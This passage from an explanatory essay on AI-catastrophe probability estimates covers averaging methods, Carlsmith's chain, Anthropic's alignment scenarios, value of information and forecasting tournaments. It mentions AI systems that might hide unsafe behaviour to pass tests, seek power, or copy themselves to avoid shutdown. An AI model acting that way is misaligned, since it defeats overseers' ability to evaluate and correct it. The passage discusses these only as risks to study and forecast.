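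That headline figure is a *geometric mean of odds*. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The geometric mean of n odds is the nth root of their product, and a mean of G corresponds to a probability of G / (1 + G). The arithmetic mean of the same 5,000 results is 9.65%.

Bates explained the low headline figure by saying that a high number later in a chain cannot make up for a low one. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and even a final step at 100% leaves the product unchanged. This explains well why most of the runs gave low results, but it does not explain a low overall probability, because the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means. Multiplying the arithmetic means of the six sets of answers gives 9.74% without a simulation, which matches the simulation's 9.65% apart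 from small effects of sampling and missing answers.

The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes from changing the type of average twice, and uncertainty about a factor does not in itself make a catastrophe less likely. The 18.7% is the product of six geometric means of odds, one for each question. Using arithmetic means instead lowers it to 9.7%. Summarising the simulated products with a geometric mean of odds, rather than an arithmetic mean, lowers it further to 1.6%.

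### The readers' objection

Several readers of the essay objected that someone who accepted its distribution should bet at 9.65%, not 1.6%. One argued that if there is a 7.6% chance that the risk is at least 35%, those cases alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall probability. That is already more than the headline figure of 1.6%.

Another reader used a game with two coins. The first is fair, and the second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal credence in each. The player wins only if both land heads, so the chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, and the mean is 25%. Suppose a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20. At 25%, the game is worth 0.25 × 80 − 0.75 × 20 = $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, and a player who used that figure would expect to lose about $11 and refuse to play. Refusing would be a mistake, because someone who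 played many such games, with a new pair of coins each time, would gain about $5 per game.

The Drake equation differs from Carlsmith's chain in the same way. Bates borrowed an illustration from the writer Scott Alexander, in which God flips a coin and creates either 10 billion alien civilisations or none. The mean is 5 billion, but there is a 50% chance of finding none, so the mean is a poor guide to what we will see. If the coin instead decides whether the risk of extinction is 3% or 33%, the probability of extinction is the mean, 18%. The mean is what we want in this second case because it averages probabilities of the event we care about, whereas the mean number of civilisations doesn't give us the probability of any particular number.

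Bates replied that the choice of average mattered less than the essay's main claim, that the risk is probably either much lower or much higher than the middling figure people quote. Bates added that any single figure loses information. Bates weakly preferred the geometric mean of odds but was not sure there was a principled reason to use it here. The essay had warned against overemphasizing 1.6%.

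This is a reasonable defence of reporting the distribution, but the essay also claimed that people who worry about AI systematically overestimate the risk. That claim depends on the 1.6% figure. Without that figure, the essay shows that the mean can be nearly 10% when the risk is probably below 3%, which is true of many mixtures.

It is also unclear what the simulated "worlds" represent. Each respondent gave a single number for each step. Someone who answered 50% might think the probability is 50% in every scenario, or might be unsure whether it is 1% or 99%, and the simulation treats both cases the same way. The spread in its results comes from differences between the respondents' best guesses, so the 33.2% is a share of combinations of answers. It matches a person's credence in low-risk scenarios only if she thinks each answer describes a way the world might be, and that all the answers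 are equally probable.

### Three summaries of one mixture

A smaller example shows what the different averages measure. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps. The probability of each is either 0.1 or 0.9, depending on facts nobody knows yet, and a person considers the two values equally likely. She also thinks the facts behind the two steps are unrelated, so for her the risk is 0.01 with probability 1/4, 0.09 with probability 1/2 and 0.81 with probability 1/4.

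| Summary | Value | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.25 | ¼ × 0.01 + ½ × 0.09 + ¼ × 0.81 |
| Median | 0.09 | The middle value |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.125 | Average the logarithms of the odds, then convert back |

Only the arithmetic mean is her probability of catastrophe. If she used either of the other two averages, the betting argument against someone who misprices bets on a coin of unknown bias would also apply to her.

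The median describes a typical scenario, as it did for the new technology with three scenarios. Spahn and Teufl (2026) use medians this way in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*. They model the chance that we would have received an alien signal by now, and report a median below 0.42 across a wide range of assumptions. The median falls below 0.06 if habitable planets usually need about 4.5 billion years to produce a space-age civilisation, as the Earth did. Someone unsure which assumptions are right needs the mean to judge how surprising the silence is, and a median of 0.06 would be compatible with a mean anywhere from 0.03 to 0.53.

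Within one person's mixture, the geometric mean of odds answers no obvious question about how likely the catastrophe is. It is the midpoint of her scenarios on a scale of log-odds, on which the distance from 1% to 0.1% is about as large as the distance from 10% to 1%. (Combining the estimates of different people is a separate problem, for which the method has serious defenders.)

The geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to small probabilities. Suppose the low value for each step is 0.001 instead of 0.1. The arithmetic mean falls only from 25% to 20%, because the most dangerous scenario is as likely and as dangerous as before. The geometric mean of odds falls from 12.5% to 0.14%. A scenario with no risk would bring it to zero, however little weight that scenario had. Bates had to change answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99% before converting them into odds. In a later check, Bates discarded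 the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, which raised the headline estimate from 1.6% to about 7%.

The tilt towards low-risk worlds also depends on describing the catastrophe as a chain. If *survival* required two steps, each with a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, the same calculation would give it a median probability of 0.09 and a mean of 0.25. Survival would then be unlikely in most worlds. Some of Bates's readers thought this described AI better, because survival requires avoiding all of the many ways things could go wrong. Bates replied that these critics should publish their own model. That would be useful, but a chain that describes one route to catastrophe doesn't estimate the risk from other routes.

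### When the steps depend on each other

The mean of 0.25 depends on the two steps being unrelated. If the same unknown fact governs both, their probabilities might always be high together or low together, or one might be high whenever the other is low.

| Relation between the steps | Possible risks | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always opposite | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Independent | 0.01, 0.09 or 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
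| Always together | 0.01 or 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.17 |

In every row, each step taken alone has an average probability of 0.5. The overall probability nevertheless varies from 0.09 to 0.41. If A and B are the uncertain probabilities of the two steps, the general rule is

E(AB) = E(A) × E(B) + Cov(A, B),

where the covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive if A and B tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Here it is 0.16 in the last row and −0.16 in the first.

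The 0.41 also follows from Carlsmith's method, provided the person learns from each step. If the two probabilities always move together, supposing that the first step has happened should raise her credence that both are high from 0.5 to 0.9, since the step is nine times as likely when they are high as when they are low. The second step then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the probability of both steps is 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. A chain of conditional probabilities therefore needs no separate correction for dependence, as long as each one really is conditional on the earlier steps.

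Carlsmith warned that people may not fully imagine what they would believe if the earlier premises were true, and so may treat the premises as less correlated than they are. His own 65% credence in premise 4 partly accounts for this correlation, since he thought premise 4 was much more likely if premises 2 and 3 were true. Two equally probable scenarios, one in which AI is hard to control and one in which it is easy, illustrate how much a failure to update can matter. The numbers for each scenario are invented so that their averages match Carlsmith's credences.

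| Premise | Hard to control | Easy to control | Average without updating | Credence after updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Product | 0.306 | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.162 |

Assuming premise 3 is true raises the credence in the hard scenario from 50% to 75%, and assuming premise 4 as well raises it to 85%, which makes the later premises more probable. With Carlsmith's figures for the other three premises, the overall probability is 5.1% without updating the credence in the hard scenario and 8.0% with updating.

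The error grows with the number of steps. One of Bates's readers imagined two people, one who gives each of six steps a probability of 10% and one who gives each 99%. Multiplying the steps gives totals of one in a million and 94%. Someone who thinks each person has a 50% chance of being right about all six steps should have a credence of 47%. If she instead assumes that either could be right about each step independently, she gives each step the average probability of 54.5% and gets a total of only 2.6%.

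Bates's simulation makes the second assumption, because it picks the answer to each question from a different random respondent. A pessimist's answer to one question is as likely to be paired with an optimist's answer to the next as with another pessimist's. When readers raised this, Bates calculated the alternative by multiplying each respondent's own six answers together and averaging the products.

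| Treatment of the answers | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed at random between respondents | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's answers kept together | about 17.3% | about 2.3% |

Bates found more correlation between the answers than chance would produce, but did not think it was serious enough to invalidate the approach, because the uncertainty already spans at least a factor of ten. Correcting for the correlation may well leave the shape of the distribution intact, but it nearly doubles the arithmetic mean, from well below the Future Fund's 15% to slightly above it.

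Whether to keep each respondent's answers together depends on why they are correlated. If respondents gave consistently high or low answers only because of their temperament, mixing answers across respondents might remove a bias. But mixing would remove a real correlation if some fact about the world would make several steps more likely at once. Carlsmith describes one such fact, the speed at which AI improves. Rapid progress would leave less time to learn from early failures, making serious damage more likely and harder to stop from spreading. That is a reason to expect the probabilities of premises 4 and 5 to rise and fall together.

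Dependence does not always matter this much. Sandberg and colleagues also treated their factors as uncorrelated, then tested two possible links between them. Life spreading between planets and gamma-ray bursts affecting many planets together both had modest effects. A forecaster has to look for common causes in each case.

A tree of possible futures, such as the five-path model in *The Economics of p(doom)*, can handle dependence between steps if the probability of each branch is conditional on the branches before it. A forecaster can also define scenarios by the common cause and estimate the whole chain separately within each. She then doesn't have to guess how much assuming one premise should change her estimate of the next. In the example above, the total is 15.1% if AI is hard to control and 0.9% if it is easy, and the average is again 8.0%.

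## Easy and hard AI alignment: one probability, different decisions

*Alignment* means getting AI systems to reliably do what people want, and nobody knows how hard it will be once those systems are more capable than people. In the last version of Carlsmith's chain, about 94% of the overall probability came from the scenario in which AI is hard to control. A precaution that works only if control is easy would therefore do very little to reduce the overall probability, even though the two scenarios were equally likely. A person choosing between precautions needs to know the probability of catastrophe in each scenario as well as the average.

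### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, described its strategy in terms of such scenarios in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which divides the possibilities by how hard it is to make advanced AI safe.

| Scenario | How hard alignment is | What Anthropic planned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods, such as training on people's ratings of answers, are largely enough | Speed up beneficial uses, and perhaps help policymakers with problems such as disruption from automation |
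| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it | Find safe ways to train powerful systems and spread them |
| Pessimistic | The problem is essentially unsolvable, so nobody should build very advanced AI | Collect evidence that safety methods fail, and sound the alarm |

Anthropic did not assign weights to the scenarios. It described its research as a portfolio that should help most in the intermediate scenarios and also show which scenario we are in.

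That was in March 2023. Anthropic does not appear to have said since, as a company, which scenario the evidence favours, but some of its senior staff have given their own views. Jan Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, wrote that he had never been so optimistic. His main evidence was automated audits, in which one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Claude models from late 2025 did much better than those from May of that year. But Leike said that researchers were still working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what today's models do, an advantage they will lose with superhuman systems. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says that more capable models have also been better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

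Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work, is more worried. In early 2024 he estimated the chances of three ways that training could go catastrophically wrong. He gave 5–10% to misalignment arising just from learning to predict text, 10–15% to later training bringing out a misaligned persona, and 20–25% to training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, producing agents that seek power. By November 2025, when he wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025), he had lowered the first estimate, already the smallest of the three, to 1–5%. He thought that researchers had met only an easy version of the persona problem and had barely encountered power-seeking, the largest of the three risks.

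Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. A critic, So8res (2026), quotes him in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* as saying in a September 2026 interview that the chance of things going wrong is "not all that high". Neither remark shows which scenario he thinks is likely, because many different mixtures of scenarios have the same average.

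### Olah's scale of difficulty

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a more detailed picture in June 2023. His graph has a difficulty scale with five marks: trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo programme, P vs NP (a famous unsolved problem in mathematics), and impossible. Three curves show how different groups spread their beliefs along the scale, and one is labelled "Anthropic". Hubinger's view remains close to that curve. He sees little evidence against the Apollo level and is somewhat sceptical of the P vs NP level.

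*How hard a problem is alignment*, an essay from early 2026, tries to place alignment on Olah's scale by counting years of work. Making steam engines safe took perhaps 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and the rocketry that led to the Moon landings took about 3.5 million. Work on AI safety so far comes to between 3,600 and 27,000. The essay's guess is that the job is 10–20% done. If that took 10,000 person-years, the whole job would take 50,000 to 100,000, which would make alignment harder than steam engines and easier than Apollo. All of this is very rough, because AI models produced the person-year estimates and "10–20% done" is a judgment about a problem whose hardest part may not have appeared yet.

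The essay argues that clear evidence for the Apollo level would justify a dramatic increase in funding, since Apollo cost about $200 billion in today's money. It also argues that clear evidence for the P vs NP or impossible levels would make an enforced pause the only rational course.

A curve on Olah's scale shows the weights on different levels of difficulty, but not how likely catastrophe is at each level, which the average also requires. Hubinger expects developers to succeed if alignment is no harder than building the steam engine, but *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that humanity probably dies even then unless governments and developers take the danger more seriously. Even if alignment is impossible, there is no harm if nobody builds the systems. The risk at each level of difficulty therefore depends on what people do. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist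 at the research group Redwood Research, has written that the risk is "very elastic to how much people try", according to Transformer.

### What an action gains

If actions change the conditional risks, we can calculate what each action is worth. Let rᵢ be the conditional risk in scenario Sᵢ without the action and rᵢ′ the conditional risk with it. The action lowers the overall probability by

w₁(r₁ − r₁′) + w₂(r₂ − r₂′) + … + wₙ(rₙ − rₙ′).

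This assumes that the action doesn't change the scenarios' weights, which is reasonable if the scenarios describe how hard alignment is, since a treaty can't make alignment easier. But a treaty could change the weight of a scenario such as "companies race to build AI", and then the formula would leave out part of the treaty's effect.

The scenarios in the invented mixture with an overall probability of 0.116 can represent easy, moderately hard and very hard alignment. Here are three things a research programme might achieve.

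| Achievement | Fall in conditional risk | Weight | Fall in overall probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the middling risk, from 0.10 to 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.015 |
| Cut the severe risk from 0.80 to 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.008 |
| Remove the mild risk of 0.01 completely | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.006 |

The best of these options helps in neither the most likely scenario nor the most dangerous one. The mild scenario has so little risk that even eliminating that risk would barely reduce the total. The severe scenario contains 69% of the total risk, but research barely affects it in this example. If the same effort could halve the severe risk, it would reduce the total by 0.04 and be the best option by far.

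Someone else might reach 0.116 with only two scenarios, one where catastrophe is certain and one where it is impossible. Research that helps only in an intermediate scenario has no value to her, because she gives such scenarios zero probability. The two people should therefore fund different work, even though they agree on the probability of catastrophe.

They would agree about a precaution that cut the risk by the same fraction in every scenario. Halving every conditional risk halves the average, so the benefit is 0.058 for both of them, and they can calculate it from the overall probability alone. The scenarios matter when an action works better in some than in others, or when it's possible to learn more before deciding.

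### What it is worth to know the scenario

Suppose a precaution halves the risk in every scenario but also does harm, perhaps by delaying useful AI for years, equal to 5% of the loss from catastrophe. If we count that loss as 1, the harm is 0.05, and the precaution is worth taking only when the risk is above 0.10.

| Scenario | Weight | Benefit minus cost | Contribution if she acts blind | Contribution if she learns the scenario first |
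|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.6 | 0.005 − 0.05 = −0.045 | −0.027 | 0 |
| Middling | 0.3 | 0.05 − 0.05 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Severe | 0.1 | 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Total | | | 0.008 | 0.035 |

Without more information, she should take the precaution, for an expected gain of 0.008. If she could learn the scenario first, she would skip the precaution in the mild one, which would raise her expected gain by 0.6 × 0.045 = 0.027, to 0.035. Decision analysts call this increase the *value of information*. Here it is more than three times the expected gain from taking the precaution without knowing the scenario.

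The information would have no value if every scenario had a risk of 0.116, because she would take the precaution whatever she learned. It can also have no value when the risks differ. With the same weights and risks of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.20, the average is still 0.116, and the precaution at least breaks even in every scenario, so learning which one is actual could not improve her decision.

The value of information also depends on the precaution's cost. If the precaution in the original example cost 0.005 or less, she could take it in every scenario without regret, and if it cost 0.40 or more, she would never gain by taking it. Information is worth most, about 0.034, when the cost is 0.058, because at that cost she is indifferent between acting and not acting unless she learns more.

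Anthropic called finding out which scenario we are in one of its top priorities. It also noted that this might be difficult, because the most pessimistic scenarios could look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. A system that passes very hard behavioural tests may be safe, or it may be capable enough to hide that it is unsafe.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a system passes a test with probability 0.9 in the mild scenario, 0.3 in the middling one, where its faults are visible, and 0.9 in the severe one, where it hides them. The overall probability of a pass is then 0.72. A pass raises the weight of the mild scenario from 0.6 to 0.75 and that of the severe scenario from 0.1 to 0.125, so the overall risk rises from 0.116 to 0.12. A failure lowers the risk to about 0.106. Both figures are above 0.10, so she takes the precaution whatever the result, and the test doesn't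 help her decide.

A different test, which revealed only whether the severe scenario was the actual one, would be worth the full 0.027, because she would act if it was and would not if it wasn't, since the risk would then be 0.04. This is a good argument for *interpretability*, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Anthropic thought that other approaches could hardly distinguish the very good case from the very bad one, but that interpretability would make the task "merely very difficult". The argument assumes that the answer comes in time to act on it. Anthropic warned that signs of a pessimistic scenario might be sudden and hard to spot, and concluded that people should act as though they may be in one until they have sufficient evidence that they are not.

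Low measured risk today doesn't settle the question either, because all three of Anthropic's scenarios allow for low risk at this stage. In October 2026, three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an outside review of what Anthropic had said about misalignment in its latest risk report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked from the report alone, without the wider access that Anthropic has since promised to evaluators. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, they questioned the method but agreed that the risk is low.

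### The complaint about "p(doom)"

People who discuss AI risk often call the overall probability of catastrophe "p(doom)". Some of them dislike the term because it makes the future sound like a single coin toss. Advanced AI could lead to many outcomes between the best and the worst, depending on whose values prevail and how completely. People who think of only two outcomes may never consider those differences.

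A defender of the term can reply that AI may have fewer intermediate outcomes than wars, which often end in negotiation. If the outcome will probably be either complete human control or a complete takeover by AI, using only two categories loses little information. Whether those extremes are that likely is a factual question, and people who expect a slow loss of human influence have good reason to want more categories.

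The better defence is that the number helps people set priorities even if it is crude. Someone who thinks things will probably be fine, with a 5% chance of disaster, might reasonably keep working at an AI company and avoid causing trouble there. That would be much harder to justify if disaster were the default outcome. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research funding agency, lowered his probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. The precaution that sacrifices 0.05 to halve every risk is worth taking at his old figure but not at his new one.

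Another complaint, which is harder to answer, is that "P(doom)" is usually not conditional on anything people do about AI, so it can sound as if nobody can change it. Someone who says 30% may be assuming that governments will regulate AI strictly, or that they will do nothing. To decide whether to support a policy, she needs at least two figures, one with the policy and one without it, because the difference between them is the policy's benefit. Greenblatt has given a figure of the first kind, writing that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety.

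### A tree with visible branches

Forecasters can publish the weight and conditional risk of each scenario alongside the overall probability. *We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington) presents an online tool from a 2026 project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme. Users choose an event and a period, then fill in a tree of scenarios with their own weights and conditional risks. The tool applies the law of total probability at each fork.

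The basic tree has four forks. The first separates worlds where AI makes the catastrophe more likely from worlds where it doesn't. Where it does, the second fork is whether the danger comes mostly from one system or from several. For a single dangerous system, the third is whether it has an internal model of the harm it is causing. A simple missile detector with the power to retaliate would not. If the system does have one, the fourth is whether it expects the catastrophe or causes it by mistake. Building the tree led the team to take mistakes by powerful, otherwise aligned systems more seriously than before.

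The tool also calculates how much the total would change if the user changed each number slightly. In the example with three scenarios, the total is most sensitive to the mild risk, because that scenario has a weight of 0.6. But removing that risk would change the total by only 0.006. Sensitivity shows where an error in the estimate would matter most, which is not always where an action would help most.

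Two users can compare their trees to find the source of a disagreement. In one of Herrington's examples, one user puts the risk at 10% and the other at 15% if the danger comes from several AI systems. Adopting the other's figure would move the first user's total by 2.2 percentage points and the second's by 2.4. This implies that they give the branch weights of about 0.44 and 0.48, so they nearly agree on how likely it is and differ mainly on how dangerous it is. Coming to agree on one branch can also push their totals further apart, if the user with the higher total is more optimistic about that branch.

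Several readers objected to the choice of forks. One thought it irrelevant whether an AI system has a model of the catastrophe, and wanted forks for how fast AI improves, whether current alignment methods will keep working and whether governments will act. Another cared most about a strong treaty and the difficulty of alignment. Herrington replied that a framework meant for everyone will contain forks that some people find meaningless and others essential. That is a fair defense of a tool for comparing opinions. Someone choosing between precautions has more reason to agree with the readers, because a fork is useful for a decision only if the best action differs between its branches. Whether alignment is solvable is such a fork, since it separates the case for more research from the case for stopping.

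### Planning only for the scenario where one's work would help

A researcher who can improve safety methods has some reason to assume that alignment is moderately hard, because that is where her work would make a difference. If none of the available actions would change the risk in a scenario, that scenario adds zero to the benefit of each, so she can ignore it when she compares them. People also have particular skills, and it would be strange for an interpretability researcher to become a treaty negotiator because her field might fail.

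Assuming the middling scenario leads her into error if she forgets to weight the result by that scenario's probability. Halving the risk in that scenario looks like a gain of 0.05, but after weighting it is only 0.015. If the gain must exceed 0.03 for the work to be worth doing, she would wrongly conclude that it does.

Optimists can make a similar mistake. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he expects current strategies to be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. That may be reasonable for someone who is almost certain of that. But in the example, a person with 60% confidence in the mild scenario would still find 95% of the risk in the other two.

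Judgments of Anthropic depend on the scenario in the same way. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* calls the company great if the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods, and considers the outlook grim for everyone if they are well beyond reach. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, considers the company's strategy deeply flawed but says it might be optimal if the risk of misalignment is negligible. Either condition can justify a strategy only if the condition is probable or the strategy does tolerably well when the condition is false.

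Ignoring a scenario is worse when some other action would help in it. Suppose a halt to AI development would cut the severe risk from 0.80 to 0.20. This would lower the overall probability of catastrophe by 0.06, four times as much as halving the middling risk would, and could justify considerably greater sacrifices. A planner who had set the severe scenario aside because her research was useless there would never compare the two options.

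Her research could also do harm in the scenario she ignores. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that safety research on the most capable models might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. Suppose such research halved the middling risk but raised the severe risk from 0.80 to 0.95 by encouraging companies to deploy sooner. The 0.015 decrease from the first change would cancel the 0.015 increase from the second, leaving the overall probability at 0.116.

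## Forecasters who disagree about human extinction

A person who doubts her own scenarios can ask other people how likely they think a catastrophe is. If one says 0.1% and another says 25%, she can *pool* their answers, which means combining them into one probability. Pooling resembles averaging over scenarios, with a forecaster in place of each scenario. In some cases it is the same calculation, but in others the average has no clear meaning.

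### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process in which 169 people made forecasts and explained them to each other. Some were experts on particular risks, and the others were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead. The table gives each group's median probabilities for the period up to 2100. "Catastrophe" is broader than extinction.

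| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, although the institute paid them for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if the participants had been Bayesians carefully weighing evidence. It is less puzzling if they were looking for evidence to confirm their views about events too far off for anyone to prove them wrong soon. The people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried others were.

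The experts were not a random sample of their fields. Readers of the FRI announcement pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out.

### Sceptics and worriers

Some critics thought the two sides had simply not talked enough, so in April and May 2023 FRI brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. FRI found them with help from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

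For eight weeks the participants read, wrote forecasts, argued online and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This definition is narrower than Carlsmith's because it leaves out a future in which AI rules over a large surviving population.

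| Group | Time | Mean | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | Start | 0.54% | 0.1% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Sceptics | End | 0.46% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | Start | 28.4% | 25% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned | End | 23.8% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The discussion caused little of even the small convergence in forecasts. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because, they said, governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Some sceptics raised their forecasts and others lowered them.

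Each side could describe the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain much of the gap. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's views left out the argument that survival requires many things to go right. The concerned group's summary did include the sceptics' argument that extinction requires many things to go wrong. As Bates's critics had found, it matters which event a forecaster describes as a chain of necessary steps.

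Eight weeks may also be too short for people to abandon a view they have held for years. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, which covers similar projects between rival scholars, about 34% of participants reported changing their beliefs and 24% reported no change. Most of the rest said it was complicated.

### What would have changed their minds

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their forecasts. They and the FRI team came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. For each question, FRI asked how likely a "yes" was and how likely catastrophe would be after a "yes", then calculated the risk after a "no". The table gives medians for five of the questions, all about events by 2030.

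| Question | Concerned: chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Sceptics: chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their views on AI risk | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their views on AI risk | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
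| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages over 4% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The first question was the most useful for reducing the disagreement, but FRI expected its answer to narrow the gap for a typical pair only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Economic growth, which people often discuss as a sign of danger, made no difference to the median member of either group.

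Part of the reason is mathematical. A forecaster who puts the probability of extinction at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance that their forecast will ever reach 1%, by the same rule that limited how often an asteroid's impact probability could reach 20%. Neither side can expect its own forecast to rise or fall on average, so a forecaster who expects the gap to shrink must expect the other side's forecast to move.

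The longer-range forecasts show more clearly where the groups differ. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned, so they gave this scenario nearly the same weight. If almost all the risk lies within it, their initial forecasts imply conditional risks of about 0.1% for the sceptics and 28% for the concerned. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. The groups were surprisingly close on the probability of a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, with medians of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned.

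### When a forecast can serve as a conditional risk

Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% and a concerned forecaster puts it at 25%. A reader can treat these numbers as conditional risks if her scenarios are "the sceptic's model of the world is right" and "the concerned forecaster's model is right", and if she would adopt either forecaster's number on learning that their model was right. She then weights each number by her credence in that model. Equal weights give 12.55%, while a weight of 10% on the concerned forecaster's model gives about 2.6%. She should also keep some weight for the possibility that both models are wrong.

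Averaging two forecasts works well if each number is what a definite theory implies, as when two research groups calculate the risk of extinction after a nuclear war from rival models of how soot spreads. But a person's overall probability is usually already an average over the theories she finds plausible, including those of her opponents. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% cannot give more than 0.6% weight to a model in which the risk is 20%, because a larger weight would by itself push her total above 0.12%. Her answer includes a judgment that the other side is almost certainly wrong, and anyone who averages the two answers replaces that judgment with their own.

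The forecasters may even agree about every conditional risk. Suppose both put the probability of catastrophe at 50% if alignment is hard and zero if it is easy. The concerned forecaster gives the hard scenario a weight of 50%, and the sceptic gives it 0.2%. Their totals are 25% and 0.1%, but neither total is the right risk in either scenario. The reader can average the totals, which amounts to giving the hard scenario a weight of 25.1%, but she would do better to choose that weight herself after asking what each forecaster knows about the difficulty of alignment.

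It helps if forecasters say whether their estimates already take other people's views into account, because estimates that don't are easier to combine. Aird (2020), who compiled a database of published estimates of existential risk, notes that the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah described his figure of about 5% as his opinion before updating on other people's views.

### Answers as evidence

A forecaster's answer can also be a sign of what she has seen. Suppose two people start with the same credence, with odds o₀, and each then studies different evidence. If the two bodies of evidence are independent, given whether the catastrophe will happen, each person's evidence has multiplied her odds by a factor of her own. Someone who had all the evidence would multiply by both factors. If the two people end up with odds o₁ and o₂, the combined odds are

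o₀ × (o₁/o₀) × (o₂/o₀) = o₁o₂/o₀.

The result depends heavily on where they started.

| Shared starting credence | Combined credence after answers of 0.1% and 25% |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25% |
| 1% | 3.2% |
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 25% | 0.1% |

In the first row, the sceptic has learned nothing that changed her estimate, so the concerned forecaster's evidence counts in full. In the last row, the reverse is true. No fixed way of averaging 0.1% and 25% can give both results. Agreement is just as hard to interpret. If two people with independent evidence both arrive at 5%, the combined credence is about 22% if they started at 1%, and 0.3% if they started at 50%.

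The sceptics and the concerned participants still disagreed after spending weeks sharing their evidence. The economist Robert Aumann proved that rational Bayesians with the same starting credences cannot disagree once their current credences are common knowledge. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* warns against relying on this result in practice, mainly because real people do not start with the same credences. That seems true of these two groups. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that many species died out after humans arrived.

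The participants treated other people's opinions as evidence, but mainly those of people like themselves. Learning that alignment researchers had changed their minds would have greatly changed the median concerned participant's forecast but left the median sceptic's unchanged. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would change their minds.

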